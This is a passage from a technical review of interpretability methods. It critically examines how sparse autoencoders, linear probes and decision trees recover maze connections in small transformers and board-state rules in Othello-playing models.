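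Related examples should also stay on the same side of the split. *ESSI* never puts patches from one image in both the training and test data. For Othello, this means splitting by game rather than by position, because consecutive positions share most of their discs.

A permutation test measures how good a result chance alone could produce. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the whole search for latents, and records the best score. In the example with ten labels, about 98% of shuffles would produce at least one latent that perfectly matches the labels or their inverse, so a perfect match on the real labels would not be evidence of a real relationship. *ShadowVIMP* uses permutations to select variables and corrects for the number of variables tested.

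Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with a confound as well as with the property, so a latent that tracks only the confound would easily pass a permutation test. It would also pass a test on held-out data from the same source. These tests can rule out chance, but only examples in which the confound and the property differ can rule out the confound.

Running the same search on a partly random SAE, like those Korznikov and colleagues trained, is a stricter comparison than shuffling the labels, because shuffling also removes any real correlation between random directions and the property.

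## Maze-solving transformers: isolating connections with decision trees

Researchers have tried linear probes, activation contrasts, sparse autoencoders and decision trees on transformers that solve mazes. In 2023 they could read a whole maze from a single token, but they did not isolate features that changed the model's path. In 2024 a team with some of the same members used decision trees to find latents for individual connections, and changed the models' paths by switching those latents on.

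### A whole maze at one token

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) focuses on two models. Jirpy, with 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, was trained on mazes with forks. Hallway, with about 1.2 million parameters, was trained only on mazes without forks, where solving the maze means following a corridor. On new 6 × 6 mazes with forks, jirpy produced the exact shortest path 82.4% of the time and hallway 24.2%.

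The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each of the four sides of each cell, at every layer, to predict whether that side had a wall. All the probes read the token that opens the path, because it comes after the full description of the maze. Jirpy's probes were most accurate at layer 2. In a wider sweep, probes were more than 90% accurate on models with a clearly decodable maze, but never passed 80% on models that performed poorly.

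The outer walls inflate these scores, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, because a probe for an outer wall can always predict "wall". A 6 × 6 maze has 144 cell sides, 24 of them on the boundary. If there is exactly one route between any two cells, 35 of the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells are connected, and each pair accounts for two sides. Predicting "wall" on the boundary and "no wall" everywhere else is therefore right for 24 + 70 = 94 sides, or 65%. An accuracy of 90% is well above this baseline, which is itself higher than 50%.

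Jirpy's maze became easier to decode at the points in training when the model's performance improved most sharply. Hallway never developed a clear linear representation of the maze at the probed token, which opens the path, but one attention head in its last layer attended mostly to cells one open step away from the current position. The researchers named this an adjacency head, though the published version of the study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), still calls the evidence for such heads preliminary. If the head does help hallway follow corridors, the model can avoid crossing walls without a clear linear representation of the maze at that token.

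The 2023 paper reports no interventions, and the team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists the causal role of the representation among its open questions. In the 2024 paper, Spies and colleagues write that the earlier work struggled to intervene on probe directions and isolated no causal features, but they give no success rates.

The choice of token could explain the failure. Later layers can look up each connection where the input lists it, so they may never read the copy at the token that opens the path. *Two failed pre-registered predictions*, a 2026 blog post about a separate transformer for 8 × 8 mazes, describes a similar case. Late in the path, a nonlinear probe identified the starting cell 20% of the time, compared with 5% on an untrained network. The author had predicted that the starting cell would not be decodable there, since choosing the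 next step requires only the current cell and the target. The distance through the maze, which the author had expected to find, was not decodable.

### Stan and Terry

For the 2024 study, Spies and colleagues trained many transformers and picked the best one for each of two ways of encoding position. They nicknamed the two models Stan and Terry:

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Learned | Rotary |
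| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |

With learned positions, a model trains a vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there. With rotary positions, each attention head instead rotates the vectors it compares by angles that depend on their positions, so attention depends on how far apart two tokens are.

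Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The connection between (4,4) and (4,5), for instance, reads

(4,4) ↔ (4,5) ;

The two cells can come in either order, and the shuffled list comes before the start, the target and the path. Walls never appear in the input. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, the project's first post, explains that a wall is just a missing connection.

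The training mazes were fully connected 5 × 5 grids and sparsely connected 6 × 6 grids, all placed within a 7 × 7 grid. Each maze had only one solution. Both models were therefore trained on all 49 cell tokens, but not on any full 7 × 7 maze.

### How a connection reaches its semicolon

The two cells of a connection appear one and three tokens before its semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to one or both of these positions. Spies and colleagues found this pattern in every example they examined.

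One of Stan's heads attends mainly to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, such as (4,4), and another attends mainly to odd cells, such as (4,5). The remaining head often splits its attention between the two cells of a connection, and sometimes attends to the odd cell in place of the odd-cell head. Since a step in any direction changes the sum by one, every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Two specialised heads can therefore gather information from both cells, whatever order they come in.

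What the heads add to the semicolon's activation is

Σₕ Σ_c aₕ,c Wₕ t_c

where t_c is the token vector of cell c, Wₕ is the matrix that head h applies to whatever it reads, and aₕ,c is how strongly the head attends to that cell. In Stan, the largest outputs from each head come from the cells it prefers to attend to. Terry's heads also seem to favour even or odd cells, but only in parts of the maze, and the pattern is much harder to see.

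Other networks have a similar first step. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a model that finds paths through trees, in which a first-layer head copies the starting point of each edge onto the token for its end point. Linear probes could then decode the whole edge from the end-point token, but not from the starting-point token, which comes too early in the sequence to receive the information. In the theoretical study *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), the construction also begins with a layer that copies each token's predecessor. Gathering the parts of an edge at one token is probably common in networks that read graphs as lists.

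From about position 100 onwards, Stan's heads wrongly attend five and seven tokens back, so each semicolon collects the connection before its own. The list for a fully connected 5 × 5 maze has 24 connections and takes up 96 tokens, so the shift begins about where such a list would end. This suggests that Stan's training included few or no semicolons at later positions.

### Training and checking the autoencoders

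Spies and colleagues trained one SAE per model for about a million steps on the residual stream after the first layer. They used "ghost gradients", which give inactive latents an artificial training signal so that they don't stay inactive permanently.

They then replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model ran, and compared the error on its output tokens with the error when they set the activations to zero:

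| | Original activations | SAE reconstruction | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 6.35 | 6.35 | 8.61 |
| Terry | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.52 |

This check is reassuring for Stan, because replacing the activations with zeros clearly raises its error, while replacing them with the reconstruction does not. Terry's error barely rises even with zeros, so a fairly poor reconstruction could also have passed. The error may also be averaged over the shuffled list of connections, most of which no model could predict, and that would hide damage to the path predictions.

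Evaluations of maze solving need to score whole paths, a point *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) makes about a recurrent network. Deleting part of the network's internal state at every step changed token accuracy by less than one percentage point but greatly reduced the share of valid paths. Spies and colleagues do show Terry solving an example maze in the same way with the reconstruction in place, and the later interventions also depend on whole paths.

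### Why comparing mazes worked only sometimes

Spies and colleagues first tried contrasting mazes with and without a given connection, which worked for only some connections. They give two reasons for this but don't report success rates.

One reason is that the relevant latents changed by unequal amounts. Suppose a connection involves two latents, and adding it raises one by 8 and the other by 1, while an unrelated latent rises by 3. No cutoff on the size of the change will select only the relevant pair, because any cutoff low enough to include the second latent also includes the unrelated one.

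The other reason is that the path is a confound. Path latents can change at many tokens, while the connection takes up only four, so path latents could easily show the larger difference when averaged over the whole input.

### Trees at the semicolon

For each connection, Spies and colleagues then trained a decision tree on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. The tree received the values of all the latents at the semicolon right after the connection and predicted whether the connection was present.

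In Terry, a single latent was enough to identify a connection. Latent 250, for example, encodes the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In the decision tree that the paper shows, one latent separates the examples almost perfectly. The latent for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) is most active at semicolons that follow those two cells, in either order.

Stan's trees used two latents for each connection. One was specific to that connection, much like Terry's latents. The other, latent 1422, appeared in the trees for all connections, and the researchers describe it as a somewhat generic semicolon latent. They call the combination a compositional code. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same arrangement, so it is not an artifact of a single SAE training run, although it could still be peculiar to Stan.

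The trees succeeded where the contrast had failed, but much of the improvement may come from the change of token. The semicolons all come before the start and the target, so nothing at a semicolon can depend on the solution, and path latents can't confound a comparison made there. In Terry, where a single latent represents the connection, a simple contrast between matching and non-matching semicolons would probably have found it too. The paper's comparison doesn't show whether trees are better than contrasts at the same token.

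The claim by Spies and colleagues that SAEs are generally better suited than linear probes to isolating world models has not been fairly tested, because the 2023 probes were applied to a different token and different networks than the SAEs. A fair test would fit a probe for each connection at Stan's and Terry's semicolons and intervene using that probe's direction.

It is also unclear whether Terry itself has a feature for each connection. The heads write a sum of two cell vectors, and the sparsity penalty favours a joint latent for such a pair, as it did for pairs of Othello squares. An SAE could therefore learn one latent per connection even if Terry stored only the two cells. The first-layer MLP might also turn the pair into something more specific. The distinction hardly matters for rerouting the model, because activating the joint latent adds both cell vectors.

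### Which examples lacked the connection?

A connection missing from a maze has no semicolon of its own, so the trees' negative examples must have come from some other token. The paper does not specify which token, and describes the 10,000 examples only as balanced between "presence" and "non-presence" of the connection.

Most readers would probably assume that the negatives were semicolons after other connections. But if latent 1422 had the same value at every semicolon, it could not help to separate one semicolon from another, and the tree would have no reason to choose it. There are several ways to explain why it appears in every tree:

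- **The negatives include other kinds of token.** Latent 1422 would then help by separating semicolons from everything else. This matters if the specific latent is also slightly active at, say, the cell tokens.
- **Latent 1422 varies between semicolons.** It might change with the position in the list, for example. If the specific latent changes with position as well, the tree could use one to interpret the other.
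- **The tree used it for a minor correction.** A split near the bottom of a tree can improve the fit by very little.

If the negatives include other kinds of token, "generic semicolon" is an accurate name for latent 1422, but the latent doesn't help identify the connection. The name is misleading if the latent's activation varies between semicolons. Spies and colleagues find no obvious trend in the examples that activate it most strongly, so those examples don't show which is the case.

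The researchers argue that the probe interventions failed because a single probe direction in a model like Stan would disturb the semicolon latent along with the connection. Whether it would also depends on the negatives. If they are semicolons too, a component that is the same at every semicolon cancels in the comparison, so the probe direction would leave it out.

A simple check would be to refit the trees without latent 1422, using only other semicolons as negatives. If the trees' accuracy stayed the same, Stan's code would be much closer to Terry's than the paper suggests. Changing only latent 1422 during a run would show whether Stan's path depends on it.

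### Do the heads build these latents?

Spies and colleagues calculated the first-layer heads' output for each connection from the formula above, using attention weights averaged over 100 examples. They then measured the cosine similarity between this output and the SAE direction for the same connection.

In Stan the agreement was excellent, but only after they combined the two latents:

connection direction = specific latent − 0.6 × latent 1422

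They chose −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity, so the match is partly the result of fitting. But adjusting one number in a 512-dimensional space could not make each specific latent match its own pair of cells, though it could remove a component that all of them share. The minus sign suggests that each specific latent already contains some of latent 1422's direction, in which case the boundary between the two may reflect how the SAE divided up the activation more than how Stan uses it.

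The other comparison needed no such adjustment. For each head in turn, the researchers replaced its output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, and measured how much the latents changed. Stan's connection latents responded to the heads that gather their cells, with the same chessboard division. The effects are scaled to each head's own maximum, so they show which connections a head matters for but can't be used to rank the heads.

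In Terry, replacing a head's output also changed the latents, but with no clear pattern in which head affected which connection. So most of the evidence that the two methods find the same thing comes from Stan, even though Terry has the simpler latents.

### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues tested whether changing a latent would change the model's path, using 200 examples for each connection. They included only examples that the model had solved correctly before the intervention, and counted an intervention as accurate if the model then behaved as it should in the altered maze.

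To add a connection to a maze that lacked it, they set the connection's latent at every semicolon to the highest value that latent had reached in a small dataset. They had to use every semicolon because a missing connection has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its latent to zero at every semicolon. The latent was nearly always zero already except at the connection's own semicolon, so the removal in effect changed its value at just one token.

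In one example, Terry received a maze with a wall between (1,2) and (1,3). With the unaltered reconstruction, it followed the original route. When the researchers switched on latent 250, it took the route that a connection between those two cells would allow.

Adding connections worked better than removing them in both models. In Stan, 35% of additions worked and every removal failed. The text gives no overall rates for Terry.

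Setting every latent to 10 was mostly less effective than setting each one to its own maximum. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the latent's maximum was 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than double Terry's maximum and slightly below Stan's.

Activating a latent this strongly at two dozen tokens is a crude change that could alter the path simply by disrupting the model. Disruption is a less plausible explanation if the new path fits the altered maze, particularly if it goes through the added connection. A useful control would be to activate another connection's latent just as strongly and count how often the model still takes the route through the first connection.

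### Why removal looked harder

The removal experiments on Stan do not show what removing latents does. Testing a removal required a maze with an extra connection, which made the input longer than those Stan had trained on, and Stan could not solve such mazes even before any latent was removed. Its heads had already begun to collect the wrong connections at about position 100. In the sweep as a whole, only models with rotary position embeddings could handle longer inputs.

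The evidence for a difference between adding and removing connections therefore comes only from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence, which would make sense because the input doesn't include walls. But the two interventions also differ in ways unrelated to how Terry represents a maze.

Adding a connection is a much larger change than removing one. In a 5 × 5 maze with 24 connections, an addition writes the new connection into 24 tokens at full strength, while a removal deletes one copy from one token. A fairer comparison would add the connection at a single semicolon, perhaps by overwriting a connection that doesn't affect the path.

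Removing a connection by zeroing its latent at the semicolon also leaves the tokens for (4,4), the connector and (4,5) in the input, so heads in later layers could reconstruct the connection. Other latents at the semicolon may also contain traces of it. One could overwrite the cell tokens' activations at the same time and check whether removals become more successful.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports a similar gap. Zeroing one of the network's two internal states at a single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points, whereas replacing that state with one from a different maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. The comparison with Terry is loose because this network is recurrent and can repair its state at later steps. The result still shows that a network may use information even when deleting it has little effect.

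### One connection more than in training

Stan fails when the input lists more connections than its training inputs did, but it can sometimes use an extra connection when Spies and colleagues add it by activating its latent. They consider this surprising and conclude that the model can reason about more connections at once than its training inputs contained.

Stan's attention heads suggest a simple explanation. An extra connection in the input adds four tokens, which pushes part of the sequence into positions that Stan has not learned to handle. Activating a latent leaves the length unchanged. The layers after the first can handle a maze with slightly more connections, as long as no token is in an unfamiliar position. Each test added only one connection, and about two thirds of the additions failed, so it is unclear how far this ability goes.

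Adding a connection to a maze with exactly one route between any two cells also creates a loop, and the training mazes had no loops. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the model had to choose between two routes, even where the latent did insert the connection.

### Does position encoding cause the difference?

Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan's two-part code arises because learned positions mix with the connection in the same activation. This is plausible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that learned position vectors enter the residual stream at the start, while rotary positions enter only through attention. But it finds that the residual stream of rotary models still carries positional information, so Terry's activations probably contain some too.

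Comparing Stan and Terry can't establish that position encoding causes the difference in their codes, because they also have different numbers of heads and each was trained only once. Two copies of Stan with different random starting weights might also have different codes. To test the explanation, researchers would need several models of each kind, all with the same number of heads.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using four image classifiers with learned positions and four with rotary ones. In the models with learned positions, about 20 of an SAE's 3,840 latents encoded where a patch lies in the image, each covering a band of rows or columns. Swapping these latents' values between patches reduced accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. The rotary models had no such latents, but the SAE was unreliable there because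 reconstruction alone noticeably changed how the model arranged the patches.

This supports the idea that position encoding affects what an SAE finds, but it doesn't confirm the maze result. In one respect the two results are opposite, since the SAE gave the clearer latents in Terry, the rotary model. This is probably because position means different things in the two tasks. Mannes and colleagues were looking for information about position in an image. In the maze input, the tokens name the cells, and a connection's place in the shuffled list is irrelevant to the maze.

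### Later maze studies

No one appears to have repeated the tree analysis on independently trained models. Spies and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 workshop on world models, and in the paper's last revision, in March 2025, they promised to release code and data on publication. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which tests language models on grid mazes, cites the result as background without checking it.

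Other maze research examines different networks and questions. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) studies a recurrent transformer that uses the same weights in two roles, one attending mostly to nearby cells and the other more widely. It intervenes on attention in five independently trained copies, all tested on the same 1,000 mazes. Training five copies each of Stan and Terry would be enough for a first look at whether the shared latent accompanies learned positional embeddings in general or is specific to one trained copy of Stan.

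## Predicting neurons and latents from the board with decision trees

The maze trees took latents as inputs and predicted a connection. Such a tree can show that a latent helps detect the connection, but not what else the latent responds to. This is partly why the role of Stan's latent 1422 is still unclear. Researchers studying Othello have fitted trees in the opposite direction, using facts about the board, such as "D4 is yours", to predict the activity of a single neuron or latent.

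Suppose a neuron is active whenever D3 is a legal move or a certain corner is full. A search for detectors of "D3 is legal" might select this neuron without revealing the second condition. A decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity can show both conditions on separate branches if its inputs include the corner.

### Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed that the model works out the board with many independent rules, each about a small part of it. They could not rule out that it also has a single general procedure. Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1. (These studies number layers from 0, so Othello-GPT's last layer is layer 7.) The neuron follows this rule:

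if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours"

The four squares form a line inwards from the edge. Playing a disc on A4 often flips the discs next to it along this line, so they then belong to the opponent of the player about to move. But the move may have flipped discs in another direction instead, so the rule is sometimes wrong.

A working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, checks the neuron in 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 and C4 did not both end up as "yours" after A4. In six of these games, one of the squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one held a "mine" disc, but the neuron was active anyway and pushed the board representation in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error. In one game, a probe read both discs as "yours" at layer 2, its output was uncertain at layer 3, and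 it read them as "mine" at layer 4. In the one case that the note traces in detail, the rule accounts for only 20% to 25% of the change in how the model represented C4.

Other neurons detect legal moves. After the opening F5, D6, C3, White can play D3 because D3 is empty, D4 is yours and D5 is mine. Lin and colleagues call such a line a pattern, and count 1,036 of them on the board. In a test on 60,000 positions, they found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for the same move with an F1 above 0.99. They excluded neurons that were active in every position, since these perfectly "detect" the presence of any pattern at all.

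Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99, and 90.6% with an F1 above 0.9. These figures may be too low. If Lin and colleagues calculated them from a total of 1,036 patterns, they included 76 that cannot occur, because those are for moves onto the four central squares, which are never empty. Without those 76, the coverage would be about 81% and 98%.

Disabling a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, while other moves changed by 0.03%. Disabling one in layer 7 raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons make a move less likely when they detect the pattern that makes it legal.

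### Fitting a tree to every neuron

Lin and colleagues chose the patterns first and then looked for neurons that matched. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, instead derives each neuron's rule by fitting decision trees. The inputs are 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square is mine, yours or empty (192), which square the latest move was on (64), and which discs it flipped (64). The trees have a depth of 4 and were trained on 6,000 games. A regression tree predicts the neuron's value as the average of the training values in each leaf. A second type of tree predicts only whether the neuron is "on", meaning above 10% of its highest value in the training data.

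In layer 5, the regression trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Singh and colleagues found that these trees fitted better than lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, and that the yes-or-no trees fitted better than RIPPER, an older method that learns lists of rules.

Lasso can predict a neuron poorly when its activation depends on several conditions all holding at once. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 when three independent conditions hold, each true half the time, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree of depth 3 predicts it perfectly. The best weighted sum gives each condition a weight of 1/4 and has an R² of only 3/7, or about 0.43, because each condition that holds raises the prediction even when the other two fail.

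The depth limit creates a similar problem for trees. If the neuron needs five such conditions, a tree of depth 4 can check only four of them:

R² = 1 − (1/64)/(31/1024) = 0.48

This neuron follows an exact rule but falls well short of the 0.7 cutoff. Rules with five conditions are not unusual in Othello, since a move that traps three discs needs one empty square, three squares that are "yours" and one that is "mine". Real board facts are correlated, so the exact values would differ, but some of the 1,135 neurons that missed the cutoff may follow rules that were too long.

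To turn a tree into a readable rule, Singh and colleagues took every path that ends in an "on" leaf. The conditions along a path are joined by AND, and the paths by OR. A regression tree has no "on" leaves, so they first split its leaves into high and low groups using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that leaves the least variation within the groups. They also simplified the conditions: "D5 is not yours and not empty" becomes "D5 is mine". A rule for a neuron that detects D3 as a legal move might then read:

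(D3 empty AND D4 yours AND D5 mine) OR (D3 empty AND E4 yours AND F5 mine)

A researcher can search these rules for every neuron that should respond to a particular pattern.

A tree may still pick a fact that merely correlates with the one the neuron uses. To check for this, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the directions of board-state probes. If the weights point along the direction for "D4 is yours", the input's component in that direction directly raises the neuron's activation, regardless of which other facts correlate with it. The trees recovered more of the facts identified this way than lasso or RIPPER did.

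Even a correct rule describes only when a neuron is active, not what it does. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each neuron's decision tree matched "G2 was flipped". Of the top four, two wrote "G2 is yours" to the residual stream, and the other two did something else related to G2.

### Disabling the neurons behind a pattern

If a neuron detects that D3 is legal along a diagonal, disabling it should hurt the prediction of D3 much more when D3 is legal that way than when it is legal along a row or column. Singh and colleagues tested this for all 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose a diagonal pattern and a straight one, both three squares long and equally far from the centre, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. From 500 games, they took the positions where only one of the two patterns was present, and zeroed all the neurons whose rules matched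 the target pattern.

| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Below 1% of its original value, 48 squares outside the centre | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Below 10% of its original value, 48 squares outside the centre | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The tenfold difference, 7.7% against 0.76%, is the most favourable comparison. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there, and with all 60 squares the ratio is about four to one. The average fall in probability was only about twice as large for the target as for the control. Some effect on the control is expected, since a neuron that detects several patterns for one move may respond to both.

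Outside the centre, the move kept at least 10% of its original probability in about two thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model must have other ways to predict these moves besides these neurons.

They also replaced the well-fitted neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values. The rules therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves.

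In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested a different set of rules, which describe which discs a move flips. Maar matched neurons to these rules, then at each move left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and fixed the rest at their averages. This reproduced the model's flips no better than fixing every neuron did, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, and says the code may have had a bug.

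The method of matching neurons to rules may also be to blame. Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Any comparison of averages can select neurons that respond to something correlated with the rule.

### Latents on a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) applied the approach to latents. The thesis studies a six-layer transformer trained on about 5.7 million random games of 6 × 6 Othello. In positions with k legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's k highest-ranked moves are legal. Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer, all with 8,192 latents. When any one of these was inserted into the model, the average stayed above 99.2%.

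Zhang supplied about 700 yes-or-no descriptors. They included the contents of each square, the discs just flipped, the directions of the flips, the previous six moves, the stage of the game, the number of discs and the number of legal moves. The trees could be up to 10 questions deep. For each latent, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached it.

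These are the shares of latents whose trees passed two cutoffs:

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

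Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts and later layers encode complex, distributed ones. But the steady decline depends on the strict cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then rises, and the SAE's share is highest in the middle layers. Many late latents have approximately correct rules, although Zhang notes that most of the trees in the last layer are too deep for people to understand.

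The 58.1% also covers only 258 of the 543 first-layer transcoder latents that were ever active, because Zhang analysed only those with at least three active and three inactive examples. The well-explained latents make up 28% of all 543, still far more than in the last layer, where the share remains below 2%.

Many of the perfect rules in early layers are also simple. One latent is active until the game contains a move on square 8. This is equivalent to "square 8 is empty", so a tree cannot show which of the two the latent encodes. Both are easy to read from the input, so these latents are weak evidence of a world model. A latent in layer 4 that is active when square 8 holds an opponent's disc is stronger evidence, because ownership depends on the flips.

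### What the descriptors leave out

A tree can only describe a unit using the facts the tree is given. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons" in Othello-GPT, which follow the move number regardless of the moves played, but the 320 facts that Singh and colleagues supplied do not include the move number. A tree for a neuron that switches on after move 40 would therefore have to use facts that become more common as the game goes on, such as "this corner is occupied", and could look like a rule about corners.

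Zhang's descriptors include the number of discs, which closely tracks the move number. They also describe legal moves in aggregate, such as how many there are, but the thesis lists none for whether a particular square is legal, which may matter more than the move number for late layers. On the standard board, 17 patterns can make D3 legal. A tree could explain a latent that detects "D3 is legal" with one question if it had a descriptor for it, but otherwise it has to reconstruct the patterns from individual squares. Late layers turn the board into legal moves, so some of the decline with depth may reflect the missing descriptors rather than a more complex representation.

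To separate missing descriptors from the limits of a single tree, Zhang also fitted random forests of 100 trees with the same descriptors and depth limit. Both the tree and the forest had an F1 above 0.9 for about 70% of latents. These are the shares for which the tree failed:

| | Only the forest passed | Neither passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| SAE latents | 7.7% | 20.0% |

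Zhang concludes that the main bottleneck is the descriptors, not tree capacity. This is true of the SAE latents, but the two problems were equally common for the transcoders. A forest can also fail because a latent has few active examples or needs a rule longer than ten questions, so the last column is an upper estimate of how often descriptors were missing.

### Thresholds, sampling and one game

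The rule a decision tree finds for a neuron can depend on how "on" is defined. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 for one pattern and 0.8 for another. If the cutoff is 10% of the maximum, the second pattern counts as "off" and disappears from the rule. A regression tree might ignore it too, because it accounts for so little of the variation. Zhang's latents avoid an arbitrary cutoff because they are exactly zero below a threshold learned in training. Changing the weight of the sparsity penalty had almost no effect on the latents, but a different optimiser setting pushed the thresholds too high and left too many latents permanently inactive.

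F1 scores also depend on the proportion of inactive examples in the test. Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples. On a balanced sample, a rule that finds every active case and wrongly includes 2% of inactive ones has a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.99. If the latent is active in only 1% of real positions, the same rule's precision falls to 0.34 and its F1 to 0.50. If Zhang's validation examples were balanced too, as the description suggests, some of the best rules would produce many false positives in ordinary games.

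Zhang argues that superposition limited how well decision trees could predict raw neurons. Zhang's evidence is that trees for latents reached an F1 above 0.99, while Singh and colleagues' trees for raw neurons levelled off at an R² of about 0.8. But F1 and R² measure different things, and the studies used different boards, descriptors and depth limits. Lin and colleagues had already found hundreds of raw neurons with an F1 above 0.99.

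The transcoders' high accuracy also does not establish that any unexplained latents reflect the original model's representations, though Zhang claims it does. Zhang trained the transcoders to predict the next move with few active latents, without requiring them to match the MLP's output. A transcoder could therefore preserve the predictions while computing them differently from the MLP.

The causal tests have the same limitation, because they change latents in the transcoder or SAE. All six also use a single 32-move game. In the clearest test, Zhang switched off the layer-0 latent for "the latest move is 32" and switched on the one for "the latest move is 18". The probability of a move that would be legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%.

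The effect was less complete when Zhang tested the board state by zeroing nine layer-4 latents related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that was legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the moves that needed the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The control zeroed one unrelated latent rather than nine. Zhang presents these tests as case studies and lists their narrow coverage as a limitation. They show that some latents can affect predictions as their rules suggest, but not how often this happens.

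### Local rules and a unified board

Zhang cites Lin et al. and Yuan and Søgaard for the view that Othello models rely on local heuristics, but Yuan and Søgaard argue that their models represent the board. The two positions are compatible because a model can use many separate rules to compute a single board representation. For example, neuron 421 follows a local rule but writes its result along the directions that probes use to read B4, C4 and D4.

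These directions also appear to be the only linear representation of the board in their layer. Singh and colleagues removed the probe directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options.

The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg does not require a model to compute the board by one general procedure or to rely on the board alone. They discuss Othello-GPT as a mixed case, in which an internal world model exists alongside "brittle heuristics" and only partly explains the model's behaviour.

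It is less clear whether the rules amount to a general procedure. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that any program looks like a mass of local checks when all its steps run in parallel. If a short description could generate the whole list of rules, the list might be an algorithm. The patterns for legal moves do have such a description. Each starts at an empty square, runs in one of eight directions, crosses one or more of the opponent's discs, and ends on one of the player's own. This description generates 1,036 patterns, and the neurons cover most of them.

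The rules for updating the board look less systematic. Lin and colleagues report that the A4 rule does not carry over to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board. Another comment suggests that the model might need imperfect rules because it cannot replay up to 60 moves one after another, as a person does. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and the finished board from an earlier move is not available in time for any layer to use it to compute the current board.

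Some of the updating does seem to follow a more general method. Maar found that most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This approximation matched the output of the attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a behavioural test to study what Othello models had learned. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on a small number of labelled games, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that generalises from the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often different answers for different positions. The Othello models instead tended to generalise according to which moves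 were legal next.

This result counts against the claim that the model's board representation guides everything it learns, but it does not show that the model lacks one. Othello-GPT's late layers convert the board into legal moves, so further training may reuse whatever information is easiest to read near the output. The model could then give the same label to two positions with different discs but the same legal moves, even if probes in the middle layers can tell them apart.

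## Interventions and behaviour: does the model use the feature?

Probes, contrasts and decision trees can find a feature but can't show that later layers use it. Researchers test this by changing the feature during a run. They can also test, without changing the activations, whether the model's answers are consistent with a single state of the world.

### Adding, removing and patching

Let v be a direction of length 1 that may encode a property, so that v·x is the activation's value along it. There are three common ways to change that value:

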